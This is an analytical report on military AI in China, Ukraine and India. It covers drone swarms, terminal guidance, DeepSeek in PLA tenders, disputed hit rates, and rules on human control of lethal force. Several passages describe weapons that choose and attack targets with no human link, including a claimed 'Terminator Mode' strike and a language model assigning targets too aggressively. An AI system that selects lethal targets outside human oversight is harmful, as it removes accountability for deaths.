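Chen reported in Aviation Week's *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* that the September 2025 parade included two new types of uncrewed combat aircraft and two new wingman drones. Janes, which specialises in military equipment, counted seven new types of drone in all. Analysts can estimate an aircraft's size from photographs and sometimes guess its role, but they can't see its software, so they can't tell whether the wingmen can fly to a firing position and track an enemy by themselves or need constant instructions.

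At Zhuhai in 2024, China also showed a model of a two-seat J-20 stealth fighter whose second crew member would presumably direct drone wingmen. The American wingmen have a published budget and have flown in public view, so they appear to be a stage ahead.

The older drones are much easier to judge. China has supplied armed Wing Loong and Rainbow drones to ten countries, including Egypt, Pakistan and Serbia, and the PLA flies its own versions. They are broadly similar to the American Reaper, which is flown remotely. The US Department of Defense considered the Divine Eagle drone semi-operational after it was seen flying intermittently from a base in the South China Sea in December 2024.

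### Swarms and their launchers

On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television gave details of a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reported the claim that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reported that China Electronics Technology Group has made a similar claim for 96 drones. The company's engineers said in a state-media video that the drones could complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "without human controls".

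The engineers' remark about losing the signal is more significant than the number of drones. Companies fly thousands of drones in light shows from a single computer, though on fixed routes. "Complete the mission" could mean flying on to targets that a person picked before the link failed, or searching for new ones, which would make the swarm autonomous.

Other evidence suggests that the PLA's interest is serious, whatever the drones can do today. One request that CSET found was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention. In one patent, Beihang University used DeepSeek's AI to improve a swarm's decisions against small drones and light aircraft.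 A swarm that attacks other drones would worry the ICRC less than one that searches for people. Chinese researchers have also trained swarms on the behaviour of hawks and coyotes, according to CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice of a Wall Street Journal article.

China is building ways to launch many drones at once. It showed truck-mounted launch pods at Zhuhai, along with an aircraft that could carry modules full of swarming drones. In December 2024 it launched its first Type 076, an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic aircraft catapult. The ship began sea trials in November 2025, according to Chinese state media, and the Pentagon expects it to carry drones.

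The PLA is also preparing to defend itself against drones. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) describes an exercise, shown on state television on 4 January, in which several waves of attack drones flew low over the sea towards a naval unit. The unit used missiles and other interceptors against them.

### Uncrewed vehicles on land and at sea

The ground vehicles at the parade could clear mines and evacuate the wounded, but people controlled them remotely. Asia Society's *China's Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* reports that two very large undersea drones also appeared, the HSU-100 and the minelaying AJX-002. Radio signals hardly travel through seawater, so an undersea drone on a long mission has to navigate and avoid obstacles by itself, though a person might still select every target it attacks.

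In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as a sign that China was catching up with the United States. Combat support can include many tasks that involve no shooting, such as carrying supplies.

In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. The PLA had already used armed robot dogs in exercises, but images of a robot carrying a gun don't show whether a person or software decides when it fires.

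### Missiles and satellites

Missiles are the strongest part of China's arsenal, and their use of AI is the hardest for outsiders to see. The US Department of Defense ranks China's hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as the world's leading force of their kind. Their speed and range do not depend on AI, which matters mainly when a missile has to find a moving ship or pick out one vehicle among others. The requests for better target recognition suggest that the PLA wants to improve this ability, but there is no public evidence of which missiles have such software.

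Satellites are easier for outsiders to count. By January 2024, China had more than 359 for surveillance and reconnaissance, over three times as many as in 2018. The Pentagon reports that China is investing in satellites that detect and track objects automatically. These could make China's existing missiles more dangerous to moving ships.

### DeepSeek and planning software

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its language models, so the PLA's suppliers can adapt them and run them on closed networks. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted dozens of DeepSeek tenders over six months. Most of the resulting contracts went to private companies. These tenders are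 still a small share of what the PLA buys, because its procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for real battle planning. The comparison shows that software can run many simulations quickly, but not that the resulting plans are good.

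Some researchers also want to run DeepSeek on drones. The full models are far too large for a small drone, which would need a much smaller version. The recognition software in most attack drones is a compact image network that needs no language model.

The supply of AI chips may limit what the PLA can do. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's technology university and seven other universities with defence ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022. Only 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, the Chinese substitute. The documents do not show whether the Nvidia chips reached China before the ban.

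### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. The first was mechanisation, which gave it modern machinery, and the second is "informatization", which connects its forces through networks and data. The third, "intelligentization", adds AI to speed up decisions and make attacks more precise. The PLA is still working on the last two.

The third stage is based on the idea that the side with better information wins. In what the PLA calls multi-domain precision warfare, a central command would collect data from satellites, ships, aircraft and other sensors. AI would search the data for weak points in the enemy's forces, such as a command post or a communications link, and the command would then attack them with whatever weapon was best placed. Most of the AI in this plan is decision support, and a commander could carry out the whole plan without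 using autonomous weapons.

Chinese military authors describe the change as inevitable. In September 2025 Chai Shan argued in the military's main newspaper that air warfare would be "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". The Washington Times (2026) called the article an internal report, although it had appeared in a newspaper. A US Air Force institute that translated it thought the article represented the official line.

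The US Department of Defense reports that the PLA is still developing its theory of intelligentized warfare and experimenting with different AI tools. The PLA also updates its doctrine slowly, while drones in Ukraine can change within weeks. The PLA's previous set of rules dated from 1999, and it issued the main document of the current set in 2020.

### Who would stay in command

China's defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, but China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that the promise leaves room for many other autonomous weapons. In its study of 2020 contracts, CSET found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about developing lethal autonomous weapons.

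More recent Chinese papers on DeepSeek recommend using the technology while keeping people in authority over it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some analysts worry that officers could lose track of how a model reached its conclusion, which would weaken oversight and make it hard to say who was responsible for a death. Supporters of wide use propose verifying the software across several organisations, adding watermarks to trace it and requiring several proofs of identity from users. These safeguards would help against spies and hackers, but would do little to help an officer decide whether a proposed target is really a missile launcher.

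The Communist Party has its own reasons to want people in charge. Each PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who makes sure that it obeys the Party. A weapon that chose its own targets would take decisions away from both. In the CSIS study *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect this shared command to slow the PLA down in a war and lead to disagreements. Decision-support software may look attractive because it could speed up decisions while leaving the final one to people.

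The PLA also hopes that such software will make up for weaknesses among its officers, according to Probasco and colleagues. This is the biggest problem with the PLA's promise of human control, because officers who rely on the software to make up for their own poor judgement are badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

War could also push the PLA to give its weapons more autonomy than it wants to. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack Chinese military networks in a conflict to confuse commanders and set them against each other. Such attacks could also cut commanders off from their drones. China would then have a reason to let drones make decisions on board, as Russia and Ukraine have had because of jamming.

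### Doubts about data, trust and combat experience

Some of the frankest criticism of Chinese military AI comes from Chinese institutions. Defence researchers who evaluated DeepSeek found that its response times varied and that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, though they thought the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Experts at a PLA artillery and air-defence academy considered the R1 model too large for small uncrewed vehicles. They preferred V3, but warned that it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The complaint about size is odd because the full versions of both models are equally large, but R1 is slower because it writes out long chains of reasoning. The warning about targets is more serious because a person relying on the model might approve an attack it should never have proposed.

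The PLA has not fought a war in decades, and its leaders know they have little combat data with which to test any of this. Ukrainian engineers can retrain their drones on images from last week's fighting, while Chinese engineers have to rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. The PLA has requested software to translate Ukrainian texts quickly. It has also created units that imitate American equipment and tactics in exercises. But if a simulation's designers are wrong about how American ships would behave, running it more times will not correct the error.

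The PLA could have serious trouble identifying and attacking targets it has not planned for, according to Jones and colleagues, who interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. Their study looks for weaknesses, so taken alone it probably overstates them. Targeting software might help if the main difficulty is sorting through data quickly. It would help less if officers are afraid to act without permission, and the recent purges of senior commanders have probably not reduced that fear.

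Corruption makes all of this harder to judge, even for Chinese leaders. Jones and colleagues list defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA in a war. Chinese commanders can read classified test results that foreign analysts won't see, but they can't be sure the results are accurate.

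## How far has Ukraine automated its drones?

By August 2026, many Ukrainian attack drones had software that steered them through the last part of the flight, but people still normally chose the targets. The government planned to produce more than 7 million drones that year, but its totals don't show how many had AI guidance. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets, yet a Ukrainian drone maker says ten drones searched for targets by themselves near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed Russian soldiers. Nobody has confirmed his account.

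### Why Ukraine wants more autonomy

Jamming is the most pressing reason to automate, because it cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, said Ukraine was already working on a future with "no connection between the pilot and UAV on the front line", according to Euromaidan Press.

Ukraine also has fewer soldiers and guns than Russia. According to *Game of drones* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, Kyiv hopes that uncrewed systems can offset Russia's superiority in conventional firepower, particularly artillery. But a single FPV strike can take three to six people, and good pilots need long training. Terminal guidance takes over for the hardest few seconds of the flight, and CSIS found that this let less skilled soldiers use the drones. It reduces the skill required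 more than the number of people, since somebody still has to fly each drone to the target area.

Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones against Russia's long-range drones, because shooting down every cheap drone with an expensive missile would soon exhaust its stocks. Steering an interceptor into a fast aircraft by hand is difficult, and Russia now also uses jet-powered drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said internal Russian documents showed plans to spend about $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*), though outsiders cannot check those documents.

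Parts of the Ukrainian forces rely mainly on fibre-optic drones, rather than autonomy, to counter jamming. These drones made up 70% of those the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But each still needs a skilled pilot. Fibre has also become much more expensive worldwide, and the defence ministry had to let manufacturers adjust their contract prices to keep supplies coming. Autonomous software becomes more attractive as pilots and fibre become scarcer.

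### Drone production and purchases

Ukraine has roughly doubled its drone production every year since 2023. The figures below, from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, cover military drones of all kinds.

| Year | Drones produced |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned |

Most of Ukraine's drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will* (2025) reported that the army would receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024. The defence ministry's Defence Procurement Agency supplied 2.4 million of them.

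Higher numbers for 2026 usually refer to what factories could make if somebody paid for the drones. TechRadar ran the headline *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, but Zelensky confirmed an annual capacity of 10 million, with plans to double it.

The procurement agency signed contracts for about $8 billion worth of drones in the first half of 2026, double the amount a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). By October it had contracted 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to a ministry press release cited in Powers' *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). That headline is wrong because the increase was almost 270%, and because it was in deliveries to one agency rather than national production, which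 the government expected to grow by only about 75%. Deliveries may have grown faster than production because the agency bought a larger share of the total in 2026, or because its 2025 deliveries came mostly at the end of the year.

Neither these totals nor the ministry's list of newly approved models separates drones with AI guidance from the rest. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) counted 238 strike copters, 231 fibre-optic drones and 42 interceptors among the models the ministry had authorised since January, but a strike copter may come with or without terminal guidance. The list also doesn't show how many of each model the army bought.

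The best public evidence on AI guidance is descriptive. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, which reach targets well behind the front. An earlier assessment, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield as of mid-2025.

### Who pays for the drones

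In 2026 Ukraine put its total defence needs, including drones, at $120 billion. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* reports that the government planned to cover half from its own budget and EU loans, and hoped partners would provide the other $60 billion. The state signs most of the drone contracts, but much of the money comes from abroad.

The EU paid out €1.2 billion on 7 October. According to Powers, another €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available by the end of 2026 was still unused then, so a lack of European money was not the immediate obstacle. Other countries supply drones directly. Rozouvan reported in *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026* that most of the British drones would come from companies based in Britain, so the spending supports British industry as well as Ukraine's. Chiu (2026) reported in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s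 $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that Germany, by contrast, financed 50,000 drones from a company whose $400 FPV drone had just destroyed a $19 million Russian helicopter.

That drone costs $400, less than a fifth of the $2,300 per drone that the Pentagon hoped to pay in the last round of Drone Dominance, though the two may differ in range, payload and electronics. Interceptors cost more, at under $2,000 each according to the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that buys them for the army. Charities mattered more early in the war, but they still pay for some equipment that units need quickly.

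Some private companies develop weapons with their own money and hope to sell them elsewhere once the weapons have a combat record. Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven system, has a small team in Kyiv that adapts its software for the front. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes Ukraine as the company's largest testing ground for military AI in modern combat.

Brave1 connects developers with the armed forces and runs an online market for their products. Units can also order through DOT-Chain Defence, a state weapons store that delivers in-stock items in about eight days. By November 2026, units had ordered more than $2 billion worth of equipment from the store's list of 1,800 items, according to *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026).

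In March 2026 the ministry began using combat data to decide what to buy. Software ranks drones by their results at the front. The General Staff uses the ranking and units' requests to draw up a list, and the agency buys what is on it. Units can also earn points for confirmed battlefield results and exchange them for equipment. This system had delivered more than 181,000 drones, robots and other items by mid-July.

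If AI guidance improves a drone's results, this system will spread it even if nobody orders units to automate. The ministry argues that using data reduces corruption and subjective choices. But the ranking may record successes more accurately than errors. Video of a burning tank is easy to count as a success, but if a drone hits the wrong vehicle out of sight, the data may show only a miss.

### What was in service by August 2026

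| System | Scale | Main work of the software | Main work of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Large-scale use since 2025 | Follows the target and steers in | Flies to the area and marks the target |
| Middle-strike drone with AI | Large-scale use in 2026 | Steers in despite jamming | Chooses the target |
| Long-range drone | About 300 made a day | Works out its position and corrects the final approach | Chooses the destination before launch |
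| Interceptor drone | Almost 950 delivered a day in December 2025 | Closes in on an incoming drone | Confirms the target |
| Ground robot | Nearly 15,000 delivered in 2025 | Usually little | Drives by remote control |
| Delta | Used across the armed forces | Combines reports on one map | Decides what to attack |

Terminal guidance usually comes as a small module that a manufacturer or workshop adds to an ordinary drone. The Fourth Law, the company whose demonstration CSIS described, makes one called the TFL-1. A photograph in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) shows a soldier using it on a drone at a test site. Because the module is separate from the airframe, Ukraine can spread the technology quickly without designing new drones.

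Long-range drones have to fly most of the way without a pilot. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts average production at 300 a day, with a goal of 1,000. According to the ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), drones with AI navigate by camera and analyse live video near the end of the flight to identify military equipment.

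That last step could make some of them autonomous weapons. If planners send a drone to a Russian airfield with a stored picture of one particular fuel tank, they have chosen the target and the drone only has to find it. But if the drone's software picks one of several parked aircraft, the software has chosen the target. The ministry's description fits both cases.

Interceptor drones have grown fastest in importance. In December 2025, the army was receiving them at a rate of more than 29,000 a month, according to The Public's *Ministry of Defence sharply increases supply of interceptor drones*. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* credited them with nearly 30% of aerial kills. Some, like the LITAVR, fly the last stretch by themselves after an operator confirms the target, but the delivery figures do not show how many can do this.

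Ground robots can carry ammunition and bring back the wounded where a truck or a stretcher party would be an easy target. The Ministry of Defence had contracted for more than 22,000 in 2026, almost double its purchases in all of 2025 (Bodnar, 2026, *Since the start of 2026, the Ministry of Defence has procured more*). Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July, has called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The robots reduce the number of soldiers in danger even if a person drives every one of them, so the size of the programme is weak evidence of autonomy.

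Ukraine's Delta is decision-support software that combines drone video and other reports on a map. Ukraine also uses Palantir's products, and Time magazine reported in early 2024 that the Ukrainian military was using them to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Commanders who once waited hours or days for data from separate systems could see it in one place. None of this requires drones with AI on board, since an ordinary artillery crew can fire at a position that software helped to find.

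### Training AI on the war

Ukraine's most unusual offer to its partners is years of video from real attacks, showing vehicles under trees, behind smoke and half destroyed. After meeting Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, in May 2026, Fedorov said partners could train their models on data from a modern war, and Ukraine would get "faster development of autonomous systems" in return.

In September Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies use 5 million frames of combat footage through the Avengers Labs platform. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the companies train their models inside a protected system and cannot take the data out of it. More than 100 companies already had access to a separate Brave1 collection of thermal and ordinary video of aerial targets, which is useful for training interceptors to recognise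 Russian drones.

Five million frames may be less data than it sounds. At 30 frames a second, it is about 46 hours of continuous video, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. A model learns more from 10,000 different vehicles than from one vehicle filmed for an hour. The collection's value depends on how engineers picked the frames and how accurately people labelled them. It will also become less useful as Russia changes its camouflage and decoys.

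The protected system keeps the raw footage from leaking, but it does less to control how companies use the models they train on it. A company that leaves with a trained model could apply that training to weapons for other customers. Each agreement determines whether this is allowed.

### Claimed hit rates

The best-known claim about AI guidance comes from CSIS, which says it raises drones' success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS based this on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who know the drones well but have reasons to present them favourably. It did not run a trial in which comparable pilots attacked comparable targets with and without the software.

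The figures are also not quite consistent. CSIS summarises them as a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of the two ranges, would be fivefold. The summary is right only if the original rate was near 20%. The figures are therefore best treated as rough impressions from people who use the technology.

It is also unclear what counts as a hit. CSIS says that Ukrainian forces expected the drones to land within a "reasonable radius", and that precision was not very high. A drone that explodes a few metres from its target may still kill or wound a group of soldiers, but it usually won't disable a tank.

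The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. In an invented example, Ukraine launches 100 drones, and 50 get close enough for the pilot to lock onto a target. The other 50 may have crashed, run out of battery or found no target. If 75% of the drones that lock on hit their targets, that is only about 38% of the drones launched. A fair comparison has to count flights from the same stage for both groups.

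Even much weaker results would make the software worth buying. At a 15% success rate, an army needs almost seven $400 drones per hit on average, which costs about $2,670. At 75% it needs 1.3 drones, so the guidance module would reduce the cost per hit if it added less than $1,600 to the price of each drone. If the true improvement were only from 20% to 40%, the module would still save money at any price below $400. This helps explain why Ukraine adopted terminal guidance without waiting for careful trials.

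| Claim | Who made it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidance raises hits from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS | Interviews, no controlled comparison |
| Interceptors with AI assistance succeed up to 95% of the time | UNITED24 Media | None given with the figure |
| The share of drones that hit is constantly falling | Makarchuk of Brave1 | His own statement, without a figure |

UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, gave the 95% figure in a photo caption. The words "as high as" mean the figure describes the best results, and it may cover only one model against slow drones in good weather. Zoria's figure for jet-powered drones was 55%. That figure doesn't measure the effect of AI either, because it doesn't compare interceptors with AI to those without it.

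Makarchuk's remark and the other two claims could all be true, though they seem to conflict. If Russia jams more of the front each month, the average performance of all drones can fall while those with terminal guidance do well. His remark is a useful corrective because he had little reason to make Ukrainian drones look bad.

Fedorov said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes. This figure compares drones with artillery and other weapons and doesn't measure how often drones hit their targets, so they could still miss most of the time.

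### The reported attack near Bakhmut in 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer and manufacturer, described the 2024 attack to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no video and no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), people later flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

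Media outlets differed in how confidently they reported this. Tom's Hardware called it the most compelling evidence so far that an AI had killed people at its own discretion. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that the maker had "confirmed" the killings, but added "if true". German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented it as the manufacturer's claim, and Semafor used "reportedly". The last two are closer to the evidence, because UNITED24 Media noted in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence of such an attack.

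Kokhanovskyy is a manufacturer and cannot really confirm his own claim. He sells drone technology and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, so he benefits from reports of an early success for autonomous drones. But admitting to an attack that much of the world would condemn carries some risk, and it would be odd to invent one at an embassy event.

His account also doesn't establish that the drones killed the soldiers or damaged the truck. There was no video from the drones, so nobody watched them choose a target or hit it. The dead soldiers and the damaged truck were found afterwards, in a place where artillery and other drones were also killing people. Flight logs or footage from another drone could settle the question, but the armed forces or the company would have to release them.

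Even if he is right, the results were modest. The ten drones hit at most about three targets, though several may have struck the same one. Some may have found no target, and others may have crashed or missed. One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown the military advantage of keeping people involved. The evidence doesn't establish that, because ten drones are a tiny sample and the software they used is two years old, but it would explain why the mission was reportedly a single test.

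### Why the Red Cross said no case was confirmed

In August 2026 Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said there was "no confirmed evidence" of fully autonomous weapons targeting people. According to the UN Geneva summary of the same briefing, he also said that autonomous weapons had caused casualties among combatants. The two statements are compatible because a weapon can kill people without targeting them, just as a ship's gun aimed at an aircraft can kill the pilot.

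The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July is one such case. The evidence is much better than for Bakhmut because investigators had the wreckage. They found a small Nvidia computer, pictures of the terrain and readable code listing the kinds of object the software would attack, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its Jetson Orin modules, which anyone can buy for several hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians.

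The software was apparently looking for propane tanks. If so, the drone was autonomous and killed people, but it was not targeting them, and Gisel's statement would still be correct even if every detail of the investigation were true. Gisel and Mélanie Régimbal declined to comment on the case, though Régimbal pointed out that AI is not the same thing as an autonomous weapon.

Most of the disagreement comes down to who picked the target before the drone locked on, and what the target was:

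| Attack | Who picked the target | A machine targeting people? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks a soldier, jamming cuts the link and software steers in | The pilot | No |
| A drone searches a road for any military truck and kills the driver | Software | No, because it targets the truck |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the gas station, software probably chose a propane tank | No, if investigators are right |
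| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Software, according to Kokhanovskyy | Yes, if it attacked the soldiers themselves |

In the first row, the drone kills a man after losing contact with its pilot, and the man may have surrendered in the meantime. The attack still does not count as autonomous because the pilot chose him as the target. In the second row, no human ever saw the driver. Whether a human chose the target decides whether an attack crosses the line that Guterres and Spoljaric drew.

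The Bakhmut case is uncertain even on this test. The phrase "everything it sees" suggests that the drones' target profiles included people, but the soldiers could have died because they were next to the truck. The inspection afterwards could show who was dead, but not what the software had locked onto.

News reports use "autonomous" for several abilities, so these cases are harder to compare. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone can strike autonomously after its operators have determined the target, which makes it semi-autonomous. According to Janes, a source in Russia's security services told the state agency Tass in September that most Ukrainian drones inside Russia fly autonomously, but the source was describing pre-programmed routes. On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. *Ukraine Drone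 Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) added that some Russian designs can also find and select targets, but the guidance system alone would not show that the drones used in Kyiv did so.

Physical evidence has similar limits, since semi-autonomous and autonomous drones can carry the same hardware. The missing antenna helped investigators in Zaporizhzhia, but if a drone has an antenna, they need its logs to know whether a pilot used it. Armies hold most of those logs for their own drones, so "no confirmed evidence" may mean that autonomous attacks on people are rare, or that the people who could confirm them have not done so.

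### Ukraine's rules on human decisions

UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. In the same article, it reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has an operational rule but no wider policy on testing, approval and responsibility. Ukraine's rule is stricter than the Pentagon's published directive, which sets out how officials can approve such weapons, but its scope is much less clear.

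Other accounts of the rule differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, without limiting it to certain targets, while Tom's Hardware describes a ban on such targeting of humans. Under that narrower version, a drone could choose an empty truck or a radar by itself. It is also unclear whether the rule applied in 2024. If it did, the attack near Bakhmut either broke it or needed an exception.

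The phrase "final stage" is a poor fit for drones with terminal guidance, which they have because the link may fail at that stage. A pilot who marks a tank from 2 kilometres away can verify the target before the lock but may not be able to check it again. These drones can therefore comply with the rule only if verification before the lock is enough. A stricter reading would forbid much of what Ukraine already does.

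Ukrainian developers tend to describe their drones as less autonomous than headlines suggest. A National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that existing systems had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. His colleague "Walrus" said Ukraine and Russia were already capable of more autonomy but did not use it widely, and he expected adoption to increase within 18 months.

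Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, Kakissis reported in October. Some people in the government and industry are nevertheless considering looser rules, and officials at the embassy event said that decision-makers were discussing this with defence companies. Yevhen Khmara, Fedorov's successor as defence minister, has stressed that technology reduces the risks for Ukrainian soldiers, which is a strong argument because Ukraine is short of soldiers.

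Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step. Air defence is a likely place for Ukraine to relax its rule first, because the targets are machines, they arrive in large numbers, and people on the ground can die if a decision comes late. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not prevent this. Attack drones at the front are a harder case because, if Makarchuk is right that they will soon fly without any link to a pilot, nobody will be able to verify the targets they find after launch.

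## What is India developing and buying?

India's defence budget for 2026–27 is Rs 784,678 crore, or $85.7 billion (a crore is ten million). The best-known sum set aside for military AI is Rs 100 crore a year, about $11 million. India spends far more on drones and missiles that contain some AI, and it used loitering munitions and targeting software against Pakistan in May 2025. Little public evidence shows which Indian weapons can choose their own targets. India's 2024 framework for trustworthy military AI does not list human oversight among its principles.

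### The defence budget and the money for AI

The budget grew by 7% from the revised figure for 2025–26, according to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses Indian budgets. The state broadcaster News On AIR gave the ministry's figure of 15%, which is higher because it uses the original 2025–26 budget, well below the revised one. Nearly half of the total goes on pay, allowances and pensions. A parliamentary committee put the money for buying equipment at about Rs 185,000 crore ($20 billion), according to LatestLY.

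The main published figures for AI funding come from a Department of Defence Production order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (February 2019). It gave the new Defence AI Project Agency Rs 100 crore a year for five years and required the army, navy and air force to each set aside the same amount from their own budgets. The total of Rs 400 crore a year is about 0.05% of the 2026–27 defence budget. The five years ended in 2024, and it is unclear whether the ministry renewed the funding.

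The table compares these sums with larger purchases, converted at the exchange rate used for the budget.

| Item | Approximate amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Project Agency, per year | $11 million | Set aside in 2019 for five years |
| AI projects of the three services, per year | $33 million | Set aside in 2019 for five years |
| Military AI centre | $33 million | In talks, April 2026 |
| Surveillance drones and loitering munitions | $32 million | Contracts, June 2025 |
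| Loitering munitions with a 100-kilometre range | $172 million | Contracts, August 2026 |
| 31 armed MQ-9B drones | $3 billion | Ordered |
| Surveillance satellites | $3.2 billion | Approved in October 2024 |
| Missiles, drones and jamming equipment | $5.7 billion | Approved in principle, July 2026 |

"Investing heavily" fairly describes India's spending on drones, missiles and satellites, but not its published spending on AI. Actual AI spending is certainly higher, because weapons contracts don't price software separately. If software made up a tenth of the August contracts, for example, it would cost $17 million, more than the AI agency's annual allocation.

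The Defence Acquisition Council's July approval was also only an agreement in principle that the forces could buy the equipment, although Gulf News' *India approves $6.3 billion defence deal for missiles, kamikaze drones, EW systems* (2026) called it a deal. The government gave no timetable and did not say whether the systems would be Indian or imported. The headline's dollar figure looks too high, since 520 billion rupees was worth about $5.7 billion at the budget's exchange rate.

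### Who runs military AI

The 2019 order set up two bodies. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which also includes the heads of the three services, senior officials and people from industry and universities. It was to meet twice a year, set the overall direction and review whether the forces used AI ethically and safely. The AI Project Agency, under the ministry's top official for defence production, was to choose projects, set technical standards and allocate the money.

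The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the ministry's research body, develops weapons and software in its own laboratories. Start-ups can work with the forces through iDEX, a scheme that sets them military problems. In one challenge, *AI as a Service along with Infra Setup*, iDEX asked for a shared platform to give users across the army AI tools for analysing data. Without one, each unit might pay for its own version of the same software.

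Money for new technology is spread over many budgets. Bhattacharjya (2025) reported in *Defence R&D* that the ministry had set up a "future warfare fund". In March 2026 a parliamentary committee asked for a separate budget heading for research on critical technologies, according to *Parliamentary panel on Defence recommends separate budget head* (2026). That heading would make it easier to see what India spends on research, but not what it spends on AI in finished weapons.

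*AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026) argues that the army, navy and air force also work too separately, and that AI cannot compare their information properly unless they share it. This is a problem for targeting because an air force radar may have tracked an object that an army drone is trying to identify.

### What is in service and what is on order

| System | What it does | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
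| Harpy and Harop | Israeli loitering munitions | Used in May 2025 |
| Agniveg | Jet-powered loitering munition | 100 delivered by June 2026 |
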